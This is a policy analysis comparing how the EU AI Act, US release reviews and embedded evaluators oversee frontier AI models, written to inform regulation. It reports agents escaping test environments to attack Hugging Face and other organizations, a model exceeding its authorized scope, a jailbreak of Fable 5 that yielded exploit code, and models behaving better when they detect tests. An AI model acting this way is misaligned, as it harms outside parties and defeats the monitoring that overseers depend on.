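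Before release, the developer must carry out a full assessment, which always covers four risks: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each one, the developer sets measurable risk levels and a safety margin. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.

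The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day the model goes on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. These are much like the conditions that Brundage and colleagues would attach to audit findings. The report also includes the system prompt, all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. A developer that repeated a test until the model passed would breach the Code if it left the failed results out of the report.

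The main difference from a release gate is that the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report and the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply.

| Event | What the developer owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute passes the threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Notification | 2 weeks |
| Developer adopts or revises its framework | Unredacted copy | 5 business days |
| Model goes on the market | Model Report | The same day |
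| Developer confirms an updated Model Report | The update | 5 business days |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Incident report | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Incident report | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Incident report | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Incident report | 15 days |

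The first deadline comes from the Act and the others from the Code. A developer acting in good faith may deliver a full Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay.

The incident deadlines run from the day the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, so they start later for a developer that monitors its customers poorly. They are also longer than aviation's 24-hour deadline. While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must send further information at least every four weeks.

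### When the report has to change

A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. Further training, new tools, a serious incident involving a similar model, or a better testing method could give it such grounds. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

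This rule applies even when a change doesn't alter the model's weights. For example, if the browser tool that Anthropic added to Opus 4.8 materially changed what the model could do, Anthropic had to reassess the model before offering the tool.

The developer must also send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. At the current pace of releases, the deadline will rarely matter, and most updates will be required by the rule on deliberate changes.

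Developers must also have independent outsiders evaluate a model before release, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Code lists at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. That is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's launches, though evaluations of different models can overlap.

After release, the developer must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for what they publish, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This amounts to regular outside testing of the public product, but the AI Office gets no standing access.

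### Rules for high-risk systems

The Act takes a different approach to AI systems with sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. Before selling such a "high-risk" system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many types, the provider does the assessment itself.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance in its technical documents do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA's change control plans work on the same principle.

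Under the high-risk rules, a large enough unforeseen change invalidates the earlier assessment. General-purpose models do not undergo this assessment, and their developers must instead keep a safety case current. The high-risk test would be hard to apply to these models anyway, because they have no single intended purpose to depart from.

The two sets of rules can also interact awkwardly. Suppose a company had built a tool for screening applicants on Gemini 3.7 Flash. When Google began sending requests to the newer model in October, the tool would have changed without any decision by the company. If the new model made the tool less accurate, the company might need a new assessment. The high-risk rules are taking effect only in stages, so there is little precedent for how regulators would treat such a case.

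### Enforcement so far

The Commission could begin enforcing the duties on general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission began using these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies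 that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Two incidents had made security urgent. In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

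The AI Office questioned both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Arab48 reported that on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies, and that the requests did not in themselves establish any breach. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it can examine models without relying on developers' results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

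Outsiders can see little of how well signatories comply. Developers file their reports through a confidential platform (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*), and the Code requires them to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. The Code requires outside testing with only the two exceptions described above, but the companies' own policies are looser. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise of external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

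### Can developers judge their own changes?

The system depends on the developer recognizing a material change. Boeing's staff had to make a similar decision about MCAS, and a developer in a hurry has the same reason to call an update small. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that signatories also have discretion over how they implement the Code.

Defenders of the Code can reply that the developer has to commit itself early, because its Model Report lists the conditions that would undermine its safety case. These can work like the pass marks in an FDA plan. If one condition were "the filter blocks fewer than 95 percent of our test attacks", it would be met whether the filter fell below that level in one large drop or six small weekly ones. But the developer writes the conditions and could make them as vague as companies' safety frameworks tend to be about acceptable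 risk. The AI Office would have to reject reports whose conditions cannot be measured.

The Code also requires checks on the people who make these decisions. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or products, and the board needs separate assurance that the process works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that internal auditors provide this assurance and report directly to the board.

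The exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one is a weaker point. A developer can use it to skip outside evaluation if the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks and poses no materially different risk. Minor increases in capability do not disqualify a model if they add no material risk. The Code is unclear about whether a model exempted this way can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of minor increases could add up to a large one without an outside evaluation.

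A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less compute quickly and materially changed what a model could do. Somebody could therefore strip the safeguards from a downloadable model without having to report it to the AI Office.

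### Staff and reach

If the AI Office checked everything itself, it would need roughly six full-time teams for Anthropic alone. This estimate assumes that officials would repeat a 20-business-day evaluation for each of the four specified risks at every launch. At Anthropic's recent pace of about sixteen launches a year, that comes to 1,280 team-days a year.

The Code avoids most of this by making developers do and pay for the testing. The AI Office can then concentrate on reports that look incomplete and ask for more samples where it has doubts. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter would go far beyond current industry practice if companies adopt it widely. Even so, staff need expertise to assess the reports, and a small team could easily miss an omission hidden by careful wording.

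The AI Office also has power only over companies that want to sell in Europe. The Act covers foreign developers that do, and the August requests reached Chinese companies. But a developer could keep its strongest model out of the EU, or offer it only to selected customers elsewhere, and it would not have to submit a Model Report for that model. The size of the European market discourages this for an ordinary product, but much less for a model whose main value lies in helping its developer build the next one.

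### Could an international agency use the same rules?

An agency could adopt much of the Code almost word for word, since little of it is specific to Europe. Developers already write the reports, so sending a copy to a second body would take little extra work. The agency would also get rules tied to changes in a model rather than to calendar dates, which neither the IAEA's old timetable nor ICAO's audit cycle could provide.

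The powers behind the Code would be harder to reproduce. The Commission can fine a company or bar it from the market without asking the UN Security Council, because the EU controls its own market. An international agency would have to rely on its members for that power, perhaps through the trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose.

An international agency would also need a way to settle disputes about what counts as a material change. In the EU, only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge. Without a court, an agency and a government backing its own developer could still be arguing over an update after the model had been withdrawn from sale.

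Secrecy is another obstacle, because a Model Report describes how a company built its model and what it plans to do to it over the next six months. American developers might share this with Brussels but refuse to share it with a body that employs officials from rival powers. The agency might then receive only summaries, as the FDA's reviewers sometimes did. As a more realistic first step, national regulators could require the same report on the same events and tell the agency which updates they received and how they responded.

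### The invented case under EU rules

Suppose the developer has signed the Code and filed a Model Report for A on day 0. What it must do on day 42 depends on its own judgment of the sixth update. If it accepts that the weaker safeguard undermines its safety case, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the update. It may find the risk unacceptable and drop the change. If it goes ahead, it has five business days to send the updated report.

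| What happens | When the AI Office learns of the weaker safeguard |
|---|---|
| Developer treats the change as material and releases it | By day 49 |
| Developer calls it immaterial, and attackers cause a serious breach on day 60 | By day 65, if the developer notices at once |
| Developer calls it immaterial, and an outside evaluator reports the gap to it on day 50 | By about day 92, if the developer delays publication as long as it can |
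| Developer calls it immaterial, and nobody outside finds it | Possibly never |

In the last row, the six-month update would be due around day 182. By then B would have been on sale for six weeks, and A might no longer count as one of the developer's most capable models.

The AI Office could learn about model B early. If B needs its own training run, which starts on day 14 and will pass the compute threshold, the developer would have to notify the Commission by day 28, six weeks before its staff start using B. No other regime so far has given the overseer such warning during training. But if the developer made B by training A further, B would be part of A's lifecycle and the developer would not have to notify the Commission again.

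The AI Office also learns little from the notification about how the developer will use B. Under the Code, the developer should judge the risks acceptable before it uses B, and giving staff access to B would be a sensible trigger point for tests. The developer need not share the results until it files B's Model Report, which is due when B goes "on the market".

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, describes it as an open legal question whether that happens on day 70 or day 140. The European Commission counts internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. If B writes the code for the developer's products, the report is arguably due on day 70. If B only helps with research, the developer can point out that the Act's definition leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market.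 *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify as exempt research, but no court has ruled on this.

Under the narrower reading, the AI Office would receive its first full account of B ten weeks after the developer began using it. The delay could be longer in practice. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

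## Government review when a model is released

The AI Office may not receive a full account of a new model until the day it goes on sale. Under a release gate, a developer may not make a model available until the reviewers have finished examining it. A government that wants a release gate has to decide what counts as a release, whom the developer must notify, what the reviewers test, how long they may take and whether they can refuse approval. In 2026 the United States tried several approaches within a few weeks, and the power to refuse approval caused most of the difficulty.

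### Testing by agreement

The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain does so through the AI Security Institute. Both depend on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, or roughly two a month since the first agreements.

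Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. This lets testers see what the model could do for someone who had bypassed every filter. Testers can also attack the safeguards. The US government, the British institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours between them doing this in the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

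A finding about abilities lasts longer than one about safeguards, because it holds until the weights or tools change.

Neither institute can stop a release. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, and published their results four weeks after it. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that CAISI is not independent because it works by agreement with the companies it tests. But companies may cooperate more candidly with a tester that has no veto, since they risk little by showing it a problem. CAISI's position is also fragile. It has no permanent legal basis, and its new director was pushed out in the spring after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

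### From a vetting plan to a voluntary order

On 4 May 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, might help oversee the reviews. Hatheway notes that even then, a bad result would not necessarily have blocked a release.

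A draft from that month would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

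Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize any compulsory licence or approval.

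The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer as few as three. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model would not be covered just because it was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but did not disclose its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later it was still confidential, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether a company had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and groups on the left and right wanted the text published, according to *A secret AI review framework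 is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just under the threshold. The case for secrecy seems weaker for the deadlines and the grounds for an adverse finding. Developers who have not seen them cannot prepare, and outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers apply them equally.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

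Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

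Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two export-control powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

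Lutnick was stretching both powers. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

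The episode began when researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5.

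Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He indicated that CAISI does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic, however, says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials thought that even a small gap in the safeguards was too dangerous in a model this capable. The evaluation has not been published, so outsiders cannot check whether this explanation is right.

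The government removed its restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with an order, issued four weeks earlier, that disclaimed any power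 of approval.

Anthropic says the new filter that came with Fable 5's return blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also stops harmless programming requests more often.

The suspension shows that a government can withdraw a model quickly if it runs on computers the developer controls. Commerce had Fable 5 switched off three days after its launch, whereas the FAA did not ground the MAX until more than four months after the first crash. But Commerce acted by private letter, without the formal review by other departments that a licence application would get. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that such one-off directives leave industry and the public unsure what threat the government is addressing.

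Nobody had settled in advance how serious a flaw had to be to justify recalling a model. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law, but that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every company. It has since proposed a system for scoring techniques that evade safeguards, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. In effect, this is a rule for when a newly discovered technique is serious enough to undo an earlier approval. But the companies it would bind are writing it, and a government would want its own say over the cut-off.

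The selective authorization created a different problem because it let the government decide who could use a model. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, on the same day that Lutnick authorized Mythos 5 for some users. Altman supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". European officials complained that they now depended on decisions in Washington. Accascina, a former United Nations development official, notes that one national administration had decided which populations could use a technology that affects people everywhere.

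### Rules with legal force

Elsewhere, developers have duties at release that do not depend on an official's letter. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. In the report, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far they involved outside evaluators. The law does not require an official to read the report or approve the model before release.

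The American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it and again before deploying it after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before going ahead. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could also deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. That would protect companies from delays caused by an understaffed reviewer, but a backlog would allow models to be deployed unexamined.

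China already reviews some generative AI services before they are offered to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials review the application before the national office does. Under the accompanying technical standard, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of sampled answers are acceptable. Much of the testing concerns political content, discrimination and the rights of others rather than cyberattacks or weapons. Companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China are exempt. Under related rules on algorithms, a provider must report changes to its filed information within ten working days, so the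 regulator learns of a change after it happens.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Time for review | Can the reviewer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the British institute | Agreement with the developer | Not fixed | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Planned release of a model over the NSA's threshold | Up to 30 days | No |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | Officials' judgment of the risk | 18 days until Commerce lifted the controls | Yes |
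| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | None | No |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | New or substantially modified model | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Yes, unless it misses the deadline |
| China's filing rules | New public service | Not fixed | Yes |

### Why review at release

A reviewer who examines models when they are released spends time on new ones, whereas a yearly inspector would see many of them only after they had been replaced. If reviews happened only at release, a developer that changed nothing would get no visits.

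The developer also has the strongest reason to cooperate just before a release, because it cannot earn anything from the new product until the review ends. An inspector who comes after the release has to threaten a penalty to get the same cooperation.

Release is also the last chance to control an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Commerce was able to have Fable 5 switched off because it ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter of 12 June could not have recalled any downloaded copies. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so a reviewer would have to judge an open-weight model mainly by what it can do without them.

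This argument is sound, but it supports a gate only where the reviewer has jurisdiction. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models, and an American gate would not stop it from doing so again. If Anthropic's tests were right, people could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, so blocking Fable 5 protected nobody from the one exploit that caused the alarm.

Release reviews could also overwhelm the reviewers. If five developers each launched a model every 22 days, as Anthropic recently did, nearly seven launches would need review each month, more than three times CAISI's past rate. If each review took 30 days, about seven would be running at any time. A threshold would reduce the number of reviews by exempting smaller models. But developers build smaller models with the same methods as large ones, and today's small model can do what last year's largest could, so the threshold would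 need regular revision.

### Harm before release

The two incidents behind the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic fell outside any release review. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Outside investigators later examined how the agents had behaved.

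Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July. They involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, and the affected evaluations went back to April, so outsiders may have learned of the earliest breach three months late.

Mythos 5 had received about as much official scrutiny as any model in the world. Commerce officials and Anthropic's staff discussed it almost daily for two weeks in June. But the officials were worried about what users could get the model to do, and these breaches came from what models did during a developer's own tests, so a longer review of the same kind might have found nothing.

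The incidents also complicate the usual call for more testing before release, because both happened while developers were running tests. The Hugging Face attack grew out of an evaluation of cyber abilities, the kind of test a pre-release review would require. A government that demanded more such evaluations without rules on containing the models during them could increase the danger. Aviation regulators address the risks of testing by controlling test flights separately from aircraft sales.

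Defenders of release gates can answer that a gate is designed to protect customers and the public from a product, not to supervise a laboratory. They can also point to OpenAI, which shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported on 28 September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Tests before a release can evidently find a serious problem and change a company's plans, even when a great deal of money is at stake.

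The case is weaker evidence for government review. OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision, two months after its agents had attacked another company and while officials and journalists were watching OpenAI closely. A developer under less scrutiny might have released the model. A binding gate would be most useful for that kind of developer, but its reviewers would have to run the right test. The June order sets its threshold by a model's cyberattack capabilities, whereas the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it exceeded its instructions. The decision also concerned public release, and a gate at that point would give the government no say over how a developer uses a shelved model internally.

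### How developers can miss or avoid the trigger

Developers mostly decide for themselves which releases to call new models. A company that expected a 60-day review for anything "substantially modified" would have a reason to issue ten small updates instead of one large one, and to keep the old name. Some would do this without meaning to evade review, because small updates are cheaper and safer to release. Comparing each update with the last reviewed version would not help if the developer considered the updates too small to report.

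"Release" is equally hard to define. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and OpenAI initially did the same with GPT-5.6. The June order handles this fairly well, because its 30 days are counted back from the first release to other trusted partners. China's rules cover only public services, so they would not apply to a model that a company supplied privately to its own staff. Adding a tool to an old model, as Anthropic did with its browser tool, can also change what customers can do with the model without a release in the ordinary sense.

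The American reviewers also depend on the developer to tell them that a model exists. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies know it has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they avoid the voluntary route. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the questions still open in July. After the June letter, a large American company would probably treat the framework as close to compulsory. Such threats work only for models the government hears about, and they might encourage a company to keep its strongest model internal, where officials are less likely to hear of it.

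### Moving the trigger earlier

Review could start earlier, when a company begins training a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used this trigger. It told companies to report training runs above 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for notification, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. A training trigger is hard to miss, because a large run takes weeks and a company knows in advance how much computing it will use. But nobody yet knows what the model can do, so a reviewer could check only the developer's plans and security.

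Triggering review at a model's first internal use would bring it closer to when the danger arises. But a developer saves many checkpoints and may try out dozens of them, so the rule would need a more specific trigger, such as the first time a model can run programs or reach the internet on the company's network. The summer's incidents suggest that the trigger should include tests. If the duty began only when ordinary staff started using a model for their work, it might still not have covered the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

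California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The requirement gives the state no right to inspect or object. The export-control letter went further, since Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both models. Commerce could in theory use the same power over a model that nobody outside the company had used, if its novel reading of the law survived in court.

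The White House has also asked for commitments that apply before release. On 29 September six companies signed its one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. They promised controls to monitor models during training and deployment and to stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These promises address the summer's incidents more directly than the June order does, but they are voluntary, and the companies will largely choose how to meet them.

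### The invented case under a release gate

Suppose the reviewers examine model A before day 0 and approve it. What they learn afterwards depends almost entirely on which events the developer has to report:

| When the developer must notify | Overseer learns of the weaker safeguard | Overseer learns of model B |
|---|---|---|
| At the release of a new model | Only if an outsider finds it | Day 140, after 70 days |
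| 30 days before the release of a new model | Only if an outsider finds it | Day 110, after 40 days |
| 30 days before a new model or a substantial modification | Before day 42, if the developer calls the update substantial | Day 110, after 40 days |
| Every three months, on risks from internal use | Only if an outsider finds it | About day 91, after 21 days |
| Before first internal use | Only if an outsider finds it | Before day 70 |

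An ordinary release review would miss the sixth update. Anthropic has promised the US government that it will report significant ways around its safeguards and share the new safeguards it builds in response, which would help a little. But a developer that weakened a filter by mistake, or to reduce complaints about blocked requests, would have nothing to report until someone exploited the weakness.

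If an outside researcher reported the weak safeguard to the government on day 50, and the government acted within three days, the developer would have to withdraw model A on day 53, after the safeguard had been weak for 11 days. Unless the developer could quickly restore the old filter, every customer would lose the model, including the great majority who had never misused it.

Counting updates as releases would catch an honestly labelled update but could delay it. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer that submitted the sixth update on day 42 might wait until day 72 for an answer, or day 102 with the extension. If the NSA still had not finished by then, the developer could release the weaker safeguard without a completed review.

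The same bill would give the NSA a real chance to refuse model B. If the developer submitted B on day 110 and the NSA used its full 60 days, the release would be delayed from day 140 to day 170. By then the developer would have been using B internally for 100 days, including 40 days before the government had seen it.

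## Evaluators working inside the companies

A release gate doesn't let a government see the weeks or months in which a developer uses a model internally. An embedded assessment might reveal much of that use by placing independent evaluators in the developer's offices, with roughly the access of an employee. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host such evaluators, but the agreements that followed differ widely in what the evaluators may see.

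### What an embedded evaluator can examine

Most outside testers so far have sent requests to a model over the internet, much as customers do. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization GovAI, argued in September 2026 that such tests reveal little about how a company uses and supervises its models internally. They want evaluators to combine three sources of information:

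- Infrastructure, such as the systems that monitor internal AI agents, the isolated environments that contain them, and unreleased models. Evaluators can attack these systems themselves instead of relying on the company's account of its own tests.
- Staff, through interviews, meetings, demonstrations and internal messages. People who build safety systems often know about gaps that nobody has written down.
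- Documents, such as incident logs, transcripts of agents' work, safety assessments and board minutes.

Each source can expose errors in the others. An incident log might show that a monitor missed something the company says it catches, and an engineer might then explain why.

Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators start with three areas. Evaluators would check whether monitors detect harmful behaviour by internal agents and whether anyone reviews the alerts in time. They would also check whether the restrictions on agents hold when monitoring fails. Finally, they would look for bad tendencies in the models, including at intermediate checkpoints, because a tendency that appears halfway through training may be hard to see in the finished model.

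Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests models for deception, warns that some models can tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. A deceptive model could therefore look harmless to an outside tester. An embedded evaluator can also read records of the model's ordinary work, when the model has less reason to suspect a test.

Working on site may be safer for the company than remote testing, which requires login credentials that an attacker could steal. An evaluator in the building can use a company laptop in a supervised room. But live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, and employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluators cannot see.

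### How long to stay and when to come

Charnock and colleagues compare three options for how long an assessment lasts and four for when it happens.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Both sides can plan staff and costs | Time may run out before evaluators have followed up a surprise |
| Flexible length, until evaluators have answered agreed questions | Evaluators can pursue findings and repeat tests | The two sides may disagree about when to stop |
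| Continuous presence | No gaps, and evaluators already know the systems when something goes wrong | It needs the most staff, and closeness may weaken independence |
| Ad hoc timing, when the company agrees | Easy to arrange, so good for trying out methods | The company can invite evaluators when it expects a good result |
| Periodic timing | Evaluators can check whether the company fixed earlier faults | The company can prepare, and the dates may miss important changes |
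| Event-based timing | Scarce evaluators go where the risk has changed | The company usually has to report the event, which may already have done harm |
| Unannounced timing | Evaluators see normal working conditions | Vetting, equipment and interviews are hard to arrange at short notice |

A company could combine several of these, such as a flexible visit every quarter and another after each serious incident. Charnock and colleagues would accept this only as a stopgap where there are too few evaluators. They recommend a continuous presence because companies change their internal systems too often for a finding to stay valid until the next visit. In a law journal article, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue more generally that AI governance should rest on ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests.

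Continuous presence also makes surprise checks much easier, because evaluators who already have passes, laptops and permission to test a filter can test it on any day.

Under the GovAI proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, covering their methods, evidence, doubts and any recommendations the company had not yet acted on. The company would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would say whether a deletion affected their conclusions. A senior employee would have to answer for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body.

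At Anthropic's recent pace, about four new models would appear between quarterly reports, so the reports would mostly help outsiders judge the company afterwards. Managers would hear the findings first and could act on them in time, but an outside regulator could act in time only if the evaluators were free to contact it between reports. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators will eventually take particularly serious concerns to a government body, though only after other routes have failed.

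### Two early engagements

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR judged that at least one of them would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence for placing evaluators inside companies. One person could examine only part of the subject in three weeks. METR's account covers whether the monitors saw and recognized harmful behaviour, but not how Anthropic's staff handled the alerts.

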